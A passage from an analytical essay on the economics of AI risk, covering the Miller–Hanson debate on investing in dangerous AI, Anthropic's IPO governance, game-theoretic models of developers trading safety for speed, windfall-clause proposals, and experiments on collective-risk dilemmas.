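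Hanson accepted Miller's logic in a commentary published with the chapter. He wrote that a share price reflects what a firm will return if money keeps its value, while people also care about what happens if it loses that value. But he called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", because they required one public company to develop an entire system in one go and remake the world overnight. Hanson told Muehlhauser that he instead expected an industry in which each firm made a small part of the product and each innovation improved that part slightly.

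Hanson also doubted that a single AI could improve itself faster than the rest of the world could innovate. Miller writes in his book that Hanson compared the idea to a James Bond villain whose few followers on a private island somehow build better weapons than a major defence contractor. In the interview, Miller conceded that his analysis was worthless to anyone who thought a foom sufficiently unlikely, and that the history of technology supported Hanson. He still saw a significant chance that an AI would go from human-level to vastly greater intelligence within days.

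The industry that developed partly matches each man's picture. Several companies compete and sell one version after another. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. An AI company can therefore earn a great deal before anyone builds AGI. This weakens the result about Paths 3 and 4, because investors may profit from a company even if they expect it to eventually choose a utopia over profit. But each leading company builds whole AI models rather than small parts of them. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the company's core business plan.

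Miller opened the interview by arguing that if a huge asteroid might hit the Earth, people should be willing to bet everything they have that it will miss, because losing the bet will not matter if it hits. Muehlhauser replied that bettors cannot move the asteroid, whereas investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and encourage others to refuse too.

Miller answered with the example of a mine that probably contains a precious metal, but where digging might wake a monster that would destroy civilisation. He argued that an investor who refuses to fund the mine achieves almost nothing, because the mine probably does not need any one person's contribution. Someone else will probably provide the money, perhaps someone who does not believe in the monster. Even if this mining company fails, another company or a country's military will eventually dig. The investor faces the danger either way,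 so might as well share the profit.

On Miller's argument, an investor should consider only the risk that their own investment adds, which he thought was zero or very small for most investors. His points about replacement money apply only to people with small stakes. The point about other miners could also persuade the mine's owner, but it depends on someone else digging about as soon and as carelessly. For a related reason, the catastrophe doesn't affect whether players act or wait in Tan's later model of a race. They all suffer it equally, so it cancels out when each compares the two options.

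### Founders and large backers

Hanson thought that Miller had also chosen the wrong kind of company. He argued that public companies mostly make investments that poorly informed stock-market speculators can feel reasonably confident about, so a private firm was more likely to attempt an ambitious AI project. By his figures, 83.2 per cent of private firms have a controlling shareholder as their manager. Such a person would probably consider what happens if money loses its value, so Hanson suggested that it might be better for private firms to do this research.

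How much influence an investor needs before a foom stops being a tie can be worked out from the earlier firm with a 30 per cent chance of riches, a 30 per cent chance of failure and a 40 per cent chance of a deadly foom. Its stock beats the bond by 24 on average for someone with no influence. Suppose that investing raises the chance of a foom by *δ*, and that the investor counts a personal loss of *D* from dying. By refusing, the investor avoids that part of the risk and keeps a bond worth 110 in the cases where the world survives as a result. The advantage of investing is therefore

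24 − *δ*(110 + *D*).

The investor refuses only if *D* reaches almost 24 million when *δ* is one in a million, or about 2,300 when *δ* is one percentage point. A sole funder whose refusal would stop the project is responsible for the whole 40 per cent, and should refuse even if *D* is zero, because the bond is certain to return 110 while the stock returns 90 on average.

Anthropic's public shareholders resemble Miller's small investors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they together hold 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a company owned by seven founders holds 50.1 per cent through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Anthropic warned buyers they could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

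In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. This fits Miller's account, but it would also fit if investors did not believe the warning. Other investors may not have considered it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares automatically to match a market index, would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

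The founders have much more influence, because any four of the seven can decide how to cast the 50.1 per cent. They own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports a warning in the filing that this voting structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. Founders with this much control can act on a fear of catastrophe that ordinary shareholders have no financial reason to consider, much as Hanson expected of controlling shareholders.

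Miller's point about other miners still applies to a founder who has control, who may believe that stopping would only let a rival build AGI first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. But if its founders thought their choices made no difference, they would have had little safety reason to unilaterally delay training the next model.

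Large backers can also have influence, but may not use it to reduce danger. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned against the decision. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. Microsoft and the other backers used their influence to restore the company's leadership, unlike small investors who take a company's course as given. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, though a nonprofit foundation with 26 per cent still appointed the board.

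Some large backers also have a reason, independent of AGI, to want faster development. Khaleej Times reports that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. All seven make chips or sell computing power, so they can profit from AI companies' spending even if their Anthropic shares never pay off.

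## The first model of a race that trades safety for speed, 2013–2021

Miller gave no formula for how far rivalry would push his conjurers when they chose how much power to summon. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave one for a similar choice, in which teams racing to build the first AI can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Shulman and Armstrong had announced this mathematical model two years earlier.

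Each team has a capability, which determines how quickly it could build an AI if it took no precautions. Capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *m*. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

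Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. If both choose complete safety, A wins and nothing goes wrong. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, and A can take it back by cutting its own safety a little. B then has to cut further, and so on.

How far the teams cut safety depends on how much each one minds losing. The model gives a team a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's success.

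The maximum capability *m* determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. A team that takes no precautions gains one point over what it would have with full safety. If *m* is 10, that point rarely changes who wins. If *m* is close to 0, the teams are almost equal, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race, and in equilibrium they take almost no precautions.

### What the teams know

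Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, then all *n* teams choose the same safety, *m*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*m*, and winning is better than losing by *se*. But in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The formula gives the safety at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. The authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case of teams not knowing their own capability, because groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

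If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Stronger teams choose more safety because they are probably ahead, while weaker teams give up safety for a better chance of winning. The danger is therefore greatest when every team happens to be weak.

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams under each assumption.

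| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *m* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *m* = 1 | *e* = 1, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which is why the risk falls to zero in some cases. If some danger remained whatever the team did, the risk would never reach zero.

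### How much safety a leader can afford

The public case is the easiest to derive. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety of *s*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety below *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *d*. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the follower's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. In the example, A leads by 0.2. If *e* is 0.5, A chooses a safety of 0.4 and B chooses 0.2. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. The chance of disaster is 60 per cent even though A was ahead from the start, because B would overtake A if A took any more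 care.

The average risk depends on how large the lead is likely to be. For two teams, small leads are the most common, and the probability density of a lead of *d* is 2(*m* − *d*)/*m*². A lead smaller than *e* brings a risk of 1 − *d*/*e*, and a larger one brings none. Multiplying the density by the risk and adding up over all leads from 0 to *e* gives, when *m* is at least *e*,

average risk = *e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²).

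This is 2/3 when *e* and *m* are both 1, and 5/12 when *e* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. The 2013 paper has a longer formula for any number of teams,

1 − *m*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*m* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*m*^*n*],

which reduces to the shorter one when *n* is 2.

### Where fear enters

The model has no separate number for the size of the disaster, because it always counts disaster as 0 and winning as 1. Fear therefore has to enter through enmity. Let winning be worth *V*, a rival's success *R*, and a disaster −*D*. On the model's scale, this makes enmity

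*e* = (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *D*).

A larger feared disaster lowers enmity, *e*, by increasing its denominator, and so makes the race safer. If a rival's success is worth nothing to the loser, *e* is *V*/(*V* + *D*), which is also the lone developer's break-even risk. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, enmity is 0.09, and the average risk for two teams with public capabilities and *m* = 1 is also about 9 per cent. If the teams' owners count only 50 of that loss, enmity rises to 0.67 and the risk to 52 per cent.

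The numerator can grow too, if the teams also start to fear a rival's success. In the next table, the prize stays at 100 and the other two values vary.

| Value of disaster | Value of a rival's success | Enmity *e* | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | 1.0 | 67% |
| −300 | −100 | 0.5 | 42% |
| −900 | −100 | 0.2 | 19% |
| −900 | −400 | 0.5 | 42% |
| −900 | −700 | 0.8 | 59% |

When the feared loss from a disaster rises from 300 to 900, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 19 per cent. But if a rival's success also becomes worse by 300, enmity (*e*) returns to 0.5 and the teams take no more care than before. If it becomes worse by 600, the same increase as for the disaster, the race is more dangerous than it was at the start. If the teams always think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, *e* stays at 1 however bad the disaster becomes.

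Even where fear makes the teams more careful, it doesn't reduce the damage they should expect, because the risk falls proportionally less than the possible loss grows. When the possible loss rises from 300 to 900, the risk falls from 42 to 19 per cent, so the expected loss rises from 125 to 168.

Someone who comes to believe that AI will be extremely powerful may fear both an accident and a rival's AI more. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can be high because states are already rivals, or because the technology would give the winner so much power that losing would threaten a state's security. They doubt that states would cut many corners to build the next fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival. Which row of the table describes a person whose fears have both grown depends on which grew faster, and the model does not determine that.

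A leader's fear of disaster makes it safer only if the follower is afraid too. Armstrong and his co-authors gave every team the same enmity, but in the public case the leader's safety depends on when the follower would stop chasing, so the follower's enmity is the one that matters. If the follower's *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of only 0.2, however much the leader fears a disaster. If the follower's *e* falls to 0.25, the same lead allows a safety of 0.8.

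Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. They find that the worse states think it would be, on average, the safer races are, or at least they are no more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other. But a state that worries more about disaster is less cautious when its rival worries less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this to happen when a democracy races an autocracy.

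### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* at 0.5 and *m* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent if nobody knows any capability, from 56 to 72 per cent if each team knows only its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. In the public case, the risk rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

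However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and *m* is large. When *m* is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, and thought that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also suggested building trust between teams to reduce enmity, and favouring research approaches in which teams gain little from carelessness.

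The paper's most surprising claim, made in its abstract, was that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The equilibria support only part of this. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but public capabilities can be safer than private ones if enmity and *m* are both low. In the first table, with *e* at 0.5 and *m* at 1, the risk is 42 per cent with public capabilities and 56 per cent with private ones.

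Publicity can either increase or reduce safety. If the teams learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful because the follower has little hope of overtaking, but if they learn that they are close, both cut their safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the 2013 model exaggerates the second effect because the highest score always wins, so the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. In their version, a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. As decisiveness increases without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

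When luck also affects who wins, a team in a close race gains less from cutting safety. In a simulation with *e* at 0.9 and *m* at 1.44, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. The researchers therefore expect openness to help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to do harm near the end. Teams that know nobody's capabilities, including their own, are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

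The paper's historical examples fit this less neatly than the algebra does. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and co-authors argue that credible information about the gap might have prevented the rush.

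This is plausible, but the episode shows a country building more weapons, which is different from taking fewer precautions with a new technology.

Seeing a rival's progress has a different effect when developers can respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, restraint is harder to sustain when developers observe a rival with a delay. Openness can also mean sharing the technology itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In the 2013 model, however, equally capable teams can still get ahead by dropping precautions, so equality is the most dangerous situation.

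### Sharing the prize

If enmity drives the race, making defeat less costly should slow it. One way to do this came from a proposal with other aims. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. They mainly wanted to help people who lost their jobs to automation, reduce inequality and keep society stable. The promised share would grow with a firm's profits as a proportion of the world economy:

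| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm that made $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share *τ* (tau) of the prize. Firms may not value the donation as much as keeping the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", *w*, which is 0 if they value it equally and 1 if they think giving the money away is as bad as a disaster. The promise changes the firms' behaviour exactly as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

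*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*).

If two firms with *e* at 0.5, *m* at 1 and *w* at 0.4 promise half the prize, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the average risk falls from 42 to 28 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.49 because the extra safety is worth more than the money it gives up. If they promise the whole prize, neither has a reason to race and the winner chooses complete safety. Firms gain even from this promise as long as *w* is below about 0.56.

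The original sliding scale would lower the risk much less, from 42 to 40 per cent in this example, because the firm with $5 trillion in profits gives away only about a tenth of them. A clause generous enough to help displaced workers may therefore be far too weak to slow a race. Tan also finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first, in a model where the timing of deployment matters.

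Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous. In this model, the danger comes from many teams, a small *m* or high enmity, so the result does not mean that firms that fear disaster more will be more eager to sign.

Firms might also want to leave the clause once they know who is ahead. A leader who can already maintain complete safety gains nothing from it. But if *w* is 0.4, a leader who can maintain a safety of only 0.4 would benefit from promising about 71 per cent of the prize. That is just enough to let the leader maintain complete safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71.

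These gains depend on every competitor signing and on the winner paying. To get every competitor to sign, Bova and his co-authors suggest a clause that takes effect only if everyone joins. Making sure the winner pays is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms would use loopholes and creative accounting to avoid paying, or break their promise outright. A firm that has just won a race for transformative AI may also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and if competitors expect this during the race, the promise will not slow them down.

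### Time, spending and staying out

Fudenberg and Koh classify the 2013 model as a static game, in which each team decides only once. A team cannot become more careful as its AI grows more capable, respond to a warning, or punish a rival for speeding up. Unlike the lone developer, teams also do not learn how to make AI safer by waiting. In the 2013 model, a team without rivals chooses complete safety, regardless of the size of the disaster it fears.

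The model also fixes each team's resources, and each point of safety takes away one point of speed. A frightened team therefore cannot hire more safety researchers without slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and how the number of firms and each firm's resources affect that division.

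Finally, every team in the model has to build AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own model, and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

This omission matters for the effect of fear. Suppose two teams each gain 100 by winning, lose 100 if the rival succeeds and lose 300 in a disaster. If capabilities are public and *m* is 1, each team, before learning its own capability, expects to lose 125 on average. If neither built, each would get 0. If only one dropped out, the other would have no rival and would choose complete safety, so the team that dropped out would lose 100, which is still better than racing. If each team lost only 100 in a disaster, racing would mean an average loss of 67, and neither would want to drop out while the other stayed. Once the feared loss from a disaster exceeds about 190, each team would rather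 drop out than race, but would prefer that the other drop out first.

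## Repeated races and experiments on shared disaster, 2008–2022

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into many rounds. In each round, two developers choose whether to follow safety precautions (SAFE) or ignore them (UNSAFE). An unsafe developer saves the cost of the precautions and moves *s* times as fast, so it finishes a *W*-round race in *W*/*s* rounds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers who tie share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

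Developers also earn a little from selling AI products during the race. The simplest results apply when the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than this income. In the paper's main example of such a race, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with 4 for the product market.

Ignoring the small amounts, two safe developers earn an average of *B*/(2*W*) each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, but may lose everything, so they earn (1 − *q*)*sB*/(2*W*). Safety is better for the pair when

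*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *q*)*sB*/(2*W*), which means *q* > 1 − 1/*s*.

To work out how developers will behave, Han and colleagues simulate a population that meets in pairs and tends to copy whoever earns more. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one earns (1 − *q*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe one gets none of the prize. In a large population, safety spreads more easily than carelessness if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

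*B*/(2*W*) + 0 > (1 − *q*)[*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)], which means *q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two bounds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these bounds, developers end up choosing unsafe play, although they would all earn more if they were all safe. In the next table, which uses the paper's prize and number of rounds, a safe developer earns 50 a round against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

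| Risk of disaster *q* | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival | Better for the pair | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 75 | 37.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 45 | 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 15 | 7.5 | Safe | Safe |

When developers put the risk of disaster at 50 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 per cent they are in a coordination game, because safety becomes the best reply to a safe rival. If their estimate rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the model would still predict an unsafe race, but a further rise to 80 per cent would shift its prediction towards safety.

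Even when the risk of disaster is 90 per cent, a developer with an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too, because a disaster can only take away its earnings. At a risk of 50 per cent, the developer would do better by being safe if a disaster also caused it a further loss of more than 75 a round.

Han and colleagues also include developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Including them doesn't change either bound, because in a short race these developers have already lost the lead by the time they respond. More competitors make matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. With five developers, the upper bound rises from 78 to 94 per cent.

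The lower bound does not measure society's tolerance for risk, because "social welfare" in this model is the developers' average earnings and leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm. This measure also favours speed, because a prize that arrives sooner is worth more per round. If delay carried no penalty, two developers would be better off playing safe at any risk above zero, and imitation would favour unsafe play up to a risk of 67 per cent.

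### A loss for one or a loss for all

The disaster in the main model is private, meaning that a safe rival loses nothing. In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the safe rival lose some or all of its earnings too, and find that neither bound changes. This is because the safe developer has already missed out on the prize and has little left to lose.

The model also assumes that nobody gets the prize if an unsafe winner has a disaster, which makes even the private disaster resemble a shared one. If disasters instead strike developers independently and a survivor can go on to win, then with *s* at 1.5, safety is better for the pair when the risk of disaster is above about 58 per cent, and imitation favours safety above about 59 per cent. The conflict almost disappears because a safe developer can profit from its rival's failure, which it could not do in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

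Sharing the loss matters more in a long race. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so developers care about their regular income. With the paper's figures, and with nobody checking for unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for disaster. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. Consistently safe developers displace unsafe ones if the risk is above 64 per cent when the loss is private, but only above 74 per cent when the safe rival loses everything too. The threshold is higher because a developer gains less from being careful if it will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway.

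The paper also concludes that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because developers may be too cautious. Part of this conclusion is doubtful because the payoff for a developer that copies an unsafe rival leaves out the risk of causing a disaster, even though that developer is itself unsafe from the second round onwards. If it bore the same risk as its rival and nobody checked for unsafe work, imitation would no longer favour safety at levels of risk where the pair would earn more by being unsafe.

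### Unequal networks

In Han and colleagues' model, any developer can meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed simulated developers on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where every developer had four neighbours, the results barely changed. On unequal networks, where a few hubs had many links and most developers had few, unsafe play became much less common in short races but did not disappear.

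Hubs were influential because their total earnings came from many races at once. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of unequal networks almost disappeared.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In short races, a few safe hubs led many other developers to become safe. In long races, fixing just the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, usually made the whole population safe, even where everyone would have earned more by taking risks.

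This gives some support to Amodei's hope that a responsible company can set an example. But developers in the simulation copy whoever earns more, so they would not follow a company whose caution reduced its earnings. The comparison is also loose because the simulation has a network of a thousand developers, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI.

### Waiting to learn

In these races, waiting benefits a developer only by lowering the chance of disaster on the way to the prize. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a rivalry between states in which waiting also gives a state time to understand the technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race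 but more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state at the top level of knowledge can deploy safely.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. As in the 2013 model, *e* is enmity, but here it is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both states have reached the middle level. If both wait until deployment is safe, each is equally likely to win and expects −*e*/2. Now suppose that one considers deploying a less powerful version once. Let *a* be the chance that this ends the race, whether through victory or disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster alone. Its expected payoff is −*d* − (1 − *a*)*e*/2, which is better than waiting if

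*ae* > 2*d*.

If *a* is 10 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the state deploys early when *e* is above 0.2, so it waits only if a disaster is at least five times as bad as losing, with both measured against winning. A greater fear of disaster can therefore stop the race, but not if the fear of losing grows in the same proportion.

The draft also finds that when enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may deploy a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so a close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. In the 2013 model, close races were the most dangerous. The results differ because, in the draft, a state that catches up has also learned how to reduce the risk.

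Safety research can also backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits as well, and if the other state catches up, both use the safer version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These figures assume that states settle on the safest equilibrium when several are possible, so real rivals might behave less safely.

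If a disaster would harm every state, the leader may also preempt its rival by deploying a risky version to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. If a disaster would harm only the state responsible, the leader no longer has this reason to preempt, though states still want to win. Stafford and colleagues find that their results about safety research and close races still hold in that case.

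### Experiments on shared disaster

In these models, the players calculate perfectly or copy whoever earns more. Experiments on climate policy give some evidence about how real people respond to a shared danger. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a group would reach a common target when failure put everyone's money at risk. Each of six players received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120, the players kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it raised less, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

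A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody contributes, a player keeps an average of €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest, 90 per cent. The whole group clearly gains by meeting the target only at the highest risk. Even at that risk, one player cannot reach the target alone, so the group faces a coordination game.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that high risk led people to contribute more, but most groups narrowly missed the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment based on the same game, reports that only about half of groups succeeded even when the risk was 90 per cent. A narrow miss is the worst result, because the players have paid for protection without getting it.

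The players knew how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know this. Groups that knew the threshold for disaster almost always cooperated to avoid crossing it, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

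A variation on Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the target is €150, the risk of loss is 90 per cent, and all six players contribute €25. Each keeps €15. A player who gives €1 less makes the group miss the target, and his expected payoff falls from €15 to €1.60. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €90 and €150. Giving €1 less raises the chance of missing it by only one in sixty. The player gains 76 cents on average, while the other five together lose €1.13. Everyone has a reason to give slightly less, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

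If the range of possible targets is narrow enough, nobody gains by giving less. In this example, the lowest possible target must be within about €13.50 of the highest. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested for such a dividing line in an experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero, which he thought was impossible.

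The result suggests that AI developers may cooperate more easily if they agree on which capabilities are dangerous than if they agree only that a catastrophe would be terrible. Nobody knows where the threshold for dangerous AI lies, so the experiment with an uncertain threshold is the closer comparison.

Both comparisons are loose, though. The players risked a few euros, and none of them could win a prize by contributing less than the others. They could also try again, which humanity could not do after its own extinction. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's paper, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again.

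### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had participants compete for a prize in a game based on Han's earlier model. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing one other company. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round.

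The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and companies that tied shared the prize. A winner that had been unsafe in every round then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner with fewer unsafe rounds. The loser did not face this risk.

The next table gives the average payoff from being unsafe in every round of a nine-round race, which is the expected length. A player who stayed safe in every round would earn 59 against a safe rival and about 5 against an unsafe one.

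| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 12 | 7 |

The researchers predicted before the experiment that participants would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe play was more common in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later. The payoffs in the table may explain these results. At 10 per cent, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does. At both 60 and 90 per cent, the better choice is to match the rival. Raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent greatly increases what a player loses by being unsafe against a safe rival, and greatly reduces what a player loses by being safe against an unsafe one, but matching remains the better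 choice.

Participants did tend to match their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of a participant acting unsafely were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove cause and effect. In the type of analysis they had originally planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

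The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Participants who had just played safe were more likely to switch to unsafe play if they were behind, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Participants who had just played unsafe while their rival played safe were slightly less likely to play unsafe again if they were behind.

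Every participant in the experiment raced against a competitor, so the results do not show how much competition increased risk-taking. Participants who played safe also never suffered from their competitor's setback. No published experiment seems to have combined a prize for finishing first with a disaster that one player can inflict on everyone.

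## Fear as a reason to found AI companies, 2010–2023

The race models of Armstrong, Han and their colleagues start with the competitors already in the race. Fear may matter most earlier, if it leads someone to enter who would otherwise have stayed out. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders or early backers who said that AI might destroy humanity. If fear led them to found or fund these companies, it may have made AI arrive sooner.

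### DeepMind and its first backers

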